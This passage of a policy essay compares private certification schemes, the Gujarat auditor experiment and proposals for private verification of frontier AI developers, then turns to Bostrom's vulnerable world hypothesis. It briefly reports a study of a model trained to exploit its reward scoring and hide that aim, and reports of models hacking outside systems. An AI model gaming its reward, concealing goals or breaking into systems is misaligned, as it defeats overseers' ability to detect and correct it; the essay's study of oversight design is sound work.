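Critics feared that private standards would settle at the lowest common denominator, and this happened with grain elevators, the buildings where farmers and merchants store grain. Explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987. A small first blast typically shakes dust off the walls and floors, which then fuels much larger explosions. The NFPA's standard concentrated on sparks and overheated machinery and did almost nothing about the dust, because the industry opposed any rule on cleaning. Yet investigators in two surveys could not identify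 what had ignited more than half of the explosions, so trying to remove every spark was bound to be incomplete. OSHA did require dust control, but took almost ten years to write the rule.

In the aircraft case, by contrast, NFPA engineers asked for more fire extinguishers and more crew training than the FAA did, without discussing what these would cost. Insurers, firefighters and sellers of safety equipment sit on many private committees, and they often push for stricter rules. Lytton summarizes Cheit as finding that unreasonable private standards were more often too strict than too lax, but Cheit's cases include only one of each. Four pairs are also too few to show which system is better. Cheit chose private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, which he trusted least, so his results show roughly what private standards can achieve at their best.

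His observations about how private bodies and government agencies think may be more useful than the scores. Private bodies tend to act early and revise their standards as they learn, whereas agencies often act once, after a disaster, and then leave the rule alone. Private bodies also know more about how companies make and use a product. But they are reluctant to protect people from misuse. One UL engineer asked why anyone should design a toaster that cannot burn you when you can simply not touch it while it is hot. UL's woodstove standard did little about creosote, a flammable deposit that causes chimney fires, because the stoves never produced any in UL's carefully controlled tests. Engineers at the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, did produce it. Agencies count injuries and care less about whose fault they are. If private standards often fail to protect people from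 carelessness, they are even less likely to protect them from deliberate misuse.

Testing laboratories also have a reason to keep products on the market, because they earn fees only from products that companies sell. Some of the gas association's laboratory staff wanted a ban on space heaters that release their fumes into the room, but the laboratories never seriously considered refusing to certify them. The committee responsible for the heaters tightened many other requirements but would not require a cheap sensor that detects a shortage of oxygen until the CPSC had done so. UL also turned down requests for a special standard for aircraft fire extinguishers because the market was too small to cover the cost. With a dangerous technology, the main question may be whether anyone should make it at all, and a certifier that depends on fees has a reason to avoid that question.

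### What kept UL and the kosher certifiers reliable

To find what makes private certification succeed, Lytton compared UL with the certifiers of kosher food, which meets the requirements of Jewish dietary law. Kosher certification worked badly at first in America. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. By the late 1930s the city and the state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 businesses. Buyers could not tell from the meat itself whether it was kosher, so a dishonest butcher could charge extra for ordinary meat with little risk of being caught.

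The Orthodox Union, a synagogue-based Jewish organization, made certification much more dependable after Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg took over its kosher service in 1950. Individual rabbis had often inspected companies that paid them directly. Rosenberg had companies pay the central office, which paid its rabbis a fixed salary whether or not they approved a product. The Union now certifies about half a million products a year. It investigates roughly 500 doubtful uses of its symbol and takes action in about 50 cases. These figures come from the certifier, but state records are consistent with them. New York officials made more than 3,700 inspections of industrial kosher producers between 2005 and 2010 and found only four violations. In 2011 the state lost ten of its eleven specialist inspectors to budget cuts. Private certifiers are less exposed to such cuts because their inspections bring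 in money.

Lytton attributes the reliability of both systems to five features of their markets:

- Buyers want the seal enough that manufacturers will pay for it.
- Certifiers compete by being trustworthy, because a good name brings in clients.
- They depend on one another. Whoever certifies ice cream relies on whoever certified the vanilla extract in it, and a scandal at one certifier harms them all.
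- A few large certifiers dominate, which makes it easier to agree on standards and enforce them.
- Some buyers watch closely. Only 8% of the people who buy kosher food in America are religious Jews, but they report suspicious labels and warn each other.

Personal conviction also helped. Many religious Jews, including the rabbis who work for the certifiers, consider it a serious sin to cause another Jew to eat forbidden food. Fire safety engineers called themselves "anti-combustion missionaries", and UL's staff accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere. The people in each field also knew one another, so word of a careless certifier spread fast.

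Lytton drew this list from two successes and did not test it against failures, so some of the features may have been unnecessary and others may matter more than he realized. Dominance by a few firms is also in tension with competition, although Lytton notes that large certifiers can compete fiercely.

It is hard to see who would demand certification and watch the certifiers if the danger fell on people who are not customers. A family that distrusts a kosher symbol can buy another brand, but the neighbours of a virus laboratory buy nothing from it and cannot apply the same pressure. They also cannot rely on insurers to monitor the laboratory, as insurers do in fire safety, if insurers refuse to cover the catastrophe.

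### When the firm pays the auditor

Certifiers have failed badly where those conditions were missing. A private auditor gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that, by Lytton's figures, killed nine people and sickened more than 22,000. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents, holes in the roof and pools of stagnant water at two of its plants. Credit rating agencies gave favourable ratings to mortgage securities that proved worthless, and an official inquiry concluded that the agencies had played an essential part in the financial crisis.

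In both industries the firm under inspection commonly pays the inspector. This looks like an obvious cause of failure, but outsiders can rarely measure its effect because nobody knows what an honest report would have contained. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, solved this problem by measuring everything twice.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their air and water emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were that an auditor needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution board to find out whether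 this system produced honest reports and whether a different one would do better.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors had apparently been competing to supply a favourable report as cheaply as possible, and many were not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for two years. The researchers chose 233 of them at random and changed their audits in four ways:

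- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

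The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced checks at some of those plants too, to test the ordinary audits. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in boiler smoke), but the true figure was 59%. The false readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not suspiciously low.

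| Particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random auditor, central payment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance fell from about 29% under the old system to about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, because the new reports still clustered under the particulate limit more than the true readings did.

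About six months after the last audits, the new system had reduced plants' average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, a moderate amount given how much plants varied. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and many of them remained above the limits. These plants had the most reason to reduce emissions because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violators. In the year before the experiment, the board had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

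The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The other changes probably depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor who didn't fear a back-check could still take a bribe, and an auditor who feared back-checks but depended on plants for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

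A libertarian could object, correctly, that Gujarat never had a real market in certification. A court had ordered the audits, the plants did not want them, and no shopper chose cloth by the honesty of the mill's pollution report. The failure could have been predicted from Lytton's conditions, but those conditions are usually absent for pollution, because the victims are not the customers. In Gujarat, competition among private auditors made the reports worse, and the remedy was to have someone other than the plant choose, pay and check the auditors, who remained private. Proposals for government-licensed private verifiers of AI developers must also specify who chooses and pays the verifier.

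Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for private environmental auditors. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's owner commissions. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported doubts about whether the auditors would be independent and whether anyone would act on their findings. Nearly half of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the board in Bihar, said the authorities would still have to act on any violations the auditors reported.

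### People who want no seal

About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a typical year, although the law allowed the state to close them for it. Some had shut down or were ineligible, but others chose to risk closure. The new system made audits more honest but did not get significantly more plants to submit them.

Manufacturers can refuse private certification, but this is a minor problem for consumer goods. A toaster maker who refuses it will struggle to find a shop that stocks the toaster, and customers who see no seal can buy a different one. The influence of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) came from people who wanted to sell, insure or build something. Someone who makes a pathogen in order to release it has no customers to lose and does not want insurance, so they have no reason to apply for a certificate.

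The people who stay out of a private certification scheme are likely to be the most dangerous. Suppose 100 laboratories work with a deadly virus. In 95 of them the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 each year, and in the other five it is 1 in 50. Together they cause a release about once every five years. If only the 95 careful laboratories join the scheme, and it cuts their risk by nine tenths, there will still be a release about once every nine years. Even if certification eliminated the risk from those 95, the interval would rise only to ten years, because the other five cause more than half of the original risk.

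Certification can reach some of these people through their suppliers. A gas utility that won't connect an uncertified heater puts pressure on the owner as well as the manufacturer, and a company that makes DNA could refuse to serve an uncertified laboratory. But this works only if every supplier refuses. If nine out of ten did, a determined customer would go to the tenth, who might earn more by serving uncertified customers. Suppliers also have no leverage where the technology needs no rare supplies or the customer already has them.

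Licensing does not automatically find such a person either, but it lets the police act before anyone is hurt. Private inspectors can help if the state gives them some of its legal powers. The 2025 Indian rules let auditors assigned by a government body enter a plant and take samples even if the owner objects. They can do this only at plants the government knows about.

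## Private verification of frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, are much easier for an inspector to find than a hidden virus laboratory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that only a few companies build such systems, so the law can keep track of them without a large new bureaucracy. Dangerous new abilities are also likely to appear in these systems first and spread to cheaper ones later. Several proposals would have private experts inspect the companies under government supervision. The proposals differ on whether inspection is mandatory and what happens to a company that fails.

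### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic first proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The current version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), starts from two weaknesses in existing policy. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical rules for AI, so they tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies. But many of those details are value judgements, such as how much risk to public health to accept for faster innovation, and voters cannot hold a standards body to account for them.

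Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets an outcome, which could be a number (how often a bank's system approves fraudulent payments) or a principle (a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in driverless cars). Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes the detailed requirements, monitors the developer and penalizes violations. The government audits the regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better inspection technology, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions, and they doubt that the public sector would build it.

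Judging private regulators by their results works best when failures are common enough to count. Driverless cars have enough accidents for a government to compare two regulators. But a regulator whose clients cause one catastrophe per century on average has about a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years. The government would have to judge that regulator's methods instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the case for private regulation assumes governments lack.

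Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary system of "private governance", in which private bodies certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their systems. The government would authorize several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. Ball does not think anyone can achieve absolute control over AI development, and aims for "a modicum of order".

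The legal protection that certification offers is worth only as much to a firm as the losses it expects to avoid. A firm worth $10 billion that faces a 1% chance of a customer doing $1 trillion of damage would value protection from that lawsuit at only about $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If it faced no other lawsuits, it would reject any certifier whose requirements cost more than that. Smaller, more frequent lawsuits would make certification more attractive, but a reckless firm could still decline it.

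Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation. It calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certified developers would receive a "rebuttable presumption", according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would assume that they had taken heightened care unless the victim proved otherwise.

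### Paying a regulator to stay vigilant

Whether oversight is compulsory or voluntary, private regulators need an incentive to look hard for danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to find out which payments give them that incentive. In their model, developers race to release a new AI capability, and a developer that skips safety work goes faster but risks a disaster. Each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. Developers see this decision, then choose how safe to be.

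In the main example, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. The government cannot tell them apart in advance, so paying every regulator the same amount would only reward the careless ones for saving money. Bova and colleagues compare two other rules. A "bounty" pays a regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back from any regulator that misses an unsafe developer.

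| Regulator's profit when developers are... | Bounty: careful | Bounty: careless | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The bounty fails when developers adapt to their regulator, because the government pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. A careful regulator deters developers from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. A bigger bounty would not help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers go back to behaving unsafely. Under the vigilant rule, a regulator that deters everyone keeps its payment, so care is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost.

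The second row of the table shows a remaining weakness. When developers are safe whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become less careful until unsafe behaviour returns. In the simulations, many regulators became careful, but some did not.

The vigilant rule also depends on the government discovering what the regulators missed. If it discovers only one missed failure in ten, a careless regulator can expect to keep nine tenths of its payments, and care is worthwhile only if the payment is more than ten times what care costs. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI developers itself and present regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation.

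They also compare private regulators with a government inspectorate that is equally good at detection. The inspectorate deters more dangerous behaviour, but because it never stops inspecting, it also slows developers down when the risk is too low to justify the delay. Private regulators stop inspecting when it is unprofitable, and this gives them the advantage on balance in the model. But the model shows that overregulation matters little once outsiders bear enough of the harm. For a technology that could kill millions of people, the case for private regulators therefore depends on their being better than the government at detecting danger, as Hadfield and Clark expect them to be.

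### The FRONTIER Act and the state laws

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal version of this model, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. The bill followed a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had not advanced by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

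The bill would make every "very large" developer hire an IVO. A developer is very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs after approving their methods and checking that they are independent of the AI industry. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would also examine models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that is enough. A developer that refused to take part could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

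The bill defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced such risks to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh them. Taken literally, this would allow a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage if the model's expected benefits exceeded $10 billion, a trade-off many people would refuse. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such decisions, but the bill leaves much of the judgment to a private firm and the officials who license it.

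The bill contains something like a vigilant incentive. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO could lose its business but would rarely have to pay damages.

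Some states have moved faster. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that in spring 2026 Connecticut created a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, while Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, failed in the 2026 session. Illinois did not adopt the IVO model, but in July it became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

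| | Must developers take part? | Who approves the verifier? | What does a developer lose by refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes, if very large | US Department of Commerce | Up to $1 million a day |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | No | State consumer protection department | Some help in court |
| California SB 813 (failed) | No | State attorney general | A shield from liability |

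The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers, and would presumably override the Illinois rule. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it imposes no requirements.

### Who can stop a developer

The FRONTIER Act would spread verification among private firms but centralize the power to stop a model in the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model, with or without an IVO's warning. An IVO could not shut down a model itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

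The Secretary could issue a provisional order at once, without a hearing if the danger left no time for one. It would last up to 45 days, during which a court could block it only on constitutional grounds. The developer could demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and the Secretary could renew it, but a federal court could overturn it. Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

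The bill would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened its security (Fortune 2026). In August the White House discussed with developers a framework for reviewing new models, but would not publish it (Fortune 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Secretary to give reasons, notify Congress and publish final orders, though with redactions.

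The US government also does some of the checking. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, expanded its agreements with developers to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The voluntary designs contain no comparable power. A developer that loses its certificate under Ball's scheme loses legal protection but can keep building. A government that wanted to stop it would have to use another law, as the administration did with export controls.

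### The White House Accord and the invited evaluators

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists these as internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but said it was only "a start".

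The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later. That may be enough to enforce promises that are easy to keep. But if skipping safety work puts a company ahead of its rivals, a moral commitment does little to change its incentives, and each company must still worry that the others will break their commitments. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not specify what they would contain.

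Two of the signatories soon gave outsiders much more access than the one-page pledge required. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

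This is probably more useful than an occasional audit, because people inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report. But the comparison with banks is too generous, because bank examiners work for authorities that can discipline the bank, and the bank cannot dismiss them. The accord does not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to keep inviting evaluators who embarrass them, and their rivals need not invite any.

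### Developers that hire their own referees

AI Frontiers objects that in nearly all these schemes the developer would choose and pay its verifier. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one, and the same pressure led the auditors in Gujarat to report that polluting factories were clean. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

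The conflict of interest could be worse for IVOs than it was for UL, which had so many manufacturers as clients that it could offend one without risking much of its income. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, and an IVO with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. The bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

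Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasizes that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities. This is better than a company evaluating itself, but the tester still depends on the builder for its fees. An August 2026 opinion piece in Fortune defends the FRONTIER Act by comparing it with drug approval and financial audits, where companies do not have the final say on their own results. A government agency approves drugs, but the bill follows the model of financial audits, in which a public company hires and pays the private firm that audits its accounts.

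Congress could fix much of this without giving up on private verifiers. The bill already lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which would work like the surprise back-checks in Gujarat if the department used a different IVO. It also forbids developers to make payment depend on the result of a separate annual audit, which checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. The bill has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations, or an amendment, could have the department assign the IVOs and pay them from a fund that all the large developers contribute to.

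Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing frontier AI. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* objects that this leaves open who will, and calls for funding that does not come from the audited companies. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that he expects some of the demand for audits to come from large customers, insurers and investors. Fortune also lists Fathom and the insurance seller AIUC among AVERI's funders. Both would benefit from a larger market for audits.

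Professional discipline for auditors could also help. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends public registers of qualified auditors, regular tests of their competence, and published penalties for misconduct. It also recommends that auditors carry insurance against their own mistakes once insurers offer it.

### What an auditor can detect

Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* sets a demanding standard for frontier AI auditing, under which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security. According to gu-log's *No Standards for AI Auditing?* (2026), the paper that accompanied the launch had contributors from 28 institutions and set out eight principles, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring matters because a developer can change a model after an auditor approves it.

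*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) shows why access matters. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that guided its training, and taught it not to admit this. Four teams who did not know about the hidden aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This is encouraging for evaluators who work inside a company, but the researchers planted only one aim, knew what it was, and used a model much weaker than today's.

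Nobody knows all the dangers of a real frontier model, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit would find. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what detection rate real private regulators would achieve, or whether a government would learn that the rate was too low in time to correct it. They add that paying regulators more may not help if auditing methods are inadequate.

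Testing can also create the danger it is meant to measure, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. An auditor who tests a model's hacking skills needs to contain the model as securely as its developer does.

OpenAI's failures went beyond detection. On the day the companies signed the White House Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Evaluators inside the company might have heard those warnings and published them. The FRONTIER Act would have required an IVO that judged the danger imminent to report it to an official who could order the company to stop.

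## When a single attacker is enough

Only a few companies can build frontier AI, so inspectors know where to find them, and each has a great deal to lose. If anyone could build a weapon at home, inspectors wouldn't know where to look, and some builders would have little to lose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been that easy to make.

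### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard would want to keep his idea secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and anyone he told could pass it on. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to close the physics departments, the dismissed researchers would wonder what the danger was and some would work it out, while scientists abroad would discover it on their own.

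In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments might confiscate batteries and glass after bombs had destroyed a few cities, and execute people who hid them. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble another bomb from the ruins, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make glass and electricity. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make, and may not be so lucky with a later invention.

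According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. The "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the present world order, and Bostrom gives it three features:

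- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

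He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |
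| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

Whether a technology belongs to Type 1 depends on both how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

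Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The remedies he considers, which include watching everyone in real time, have serious drawbacks that he mostly leaves aside.

### The arithmetic of proliferation

Suppose n people hold a dangerous technology and each has a chance p of using it in a given year. Each refrains with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one use is

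1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the results when p is one in a million.

| Holders | Chance of at least one use in a year | Years until a use is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 693 |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 |
| 180,000 | 16% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.7 |

A million holders would, between them, use the technology once a year on average. The chance of at least one use in any given year is 63% rather than 100% because some years would have several uses and others none.

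Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to estimate how long a civilization would survive if the first use destroyed it. He counted about two people who could now end civilization with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he searched a medical research database and found about 180,000 names that each appeared on at least five papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. That is a rough upper limit on how many people could exploit a civilization-ending technique if somebody discovered one. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms.

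Each additional holder shortens the expected survival time by less than the one before. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), adding one person to 3,000 holders takes 28 days off the time until a use is as likely as not, while adding one to 30,000 takes off less than seven hours. This is a reason to stop proliferation while there are still few holders.

Nobody has measured p, and the results depend heavily on it. When the risk is small, it is roughly n times p, so a million holders with a one-in-a-billion chance each are about as dangerous as a thousand with a one-in-a-million chance. To keep the risk from a million holders to 1% per decade, p would have to be about one in a billion. Sotos suspects that human nature may make a value that low impossible.

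### People whom punishment does not deter

Lawsuits, boycotts and prison sentences can lower p for people who care about their money, reputation or freedom. Suppose that such people account for 90% of the risk from the million holders in the table, and that these penalties deter all of them. The chance of at least one use in a year falls from 63% to just under 10%. But the remaining holders pose the same risk every year, so the chance of at least one use over ten years is still 63%.

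Concern for reputation restrains only people who expect to deal with others afterwards, and punishment comes too late if the first use destroys civilization. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every culprit. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. This figure is a guess. His list of motives for destroying a city also includes extortion. Extortionists usually want to live to collect the money, so threats or bargaining may work on some of the people he has in mind.

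Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual by persuading or treating potential attackers would reduce the risk from easily used technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed is somewhere from one to 10,000, with an equal chance of falling within each doubling. Cutting the residual to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 attackers are needed. That range is one of about 13 doublings, so its probability is about 7.5%.

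Halving the number of willing people cuts the risk of an attack by a much larger proportion when few of them have the means. If n times p is 0.001, halving it halves the yearly risk. If n times p is 10, halving it lowers the risk only from almost 100% to 99%. Persuasion therefore works best alongside measures that limit how many people have the technology.

### Well-meaning people who make mistakes

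A technology can also do great harm without anyone wanting it to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, but can each take a risky step alone. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was the greater danger.

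In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and each estimate includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. If people judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% for four people, 82% for ten and 97% for twenty. The formula is the same as for proliferation, but p is now the chance of an honest mistake, which may be far higher than the chance of malice.

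People who know about the curse can correct for it. A scientist deciding whether to publish a risky paper might reason that her choice matters only if nobody else would publish it. In that case, the others probably all think it harmful, so she should doubt her own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this remedy but question how many people would reason so carefully. They also suggest discussing the evidence together or deferring to a group.

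*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out how much careful reasoning alone would help. In one example, 15 scientists each judge whether a paper would do good or harm, and each is right 75% of the time. If each acted on their own judgement, at least one would publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time. In one equilibrium of the post's model, a scientist who thinks the paper is beneficial publishes it only about 15% of the time. Somebody then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, but sometimes nobody publishes a beneficial one. If the scientists decided by majority vote, they would publish a harmful paper only about 2% of the time.

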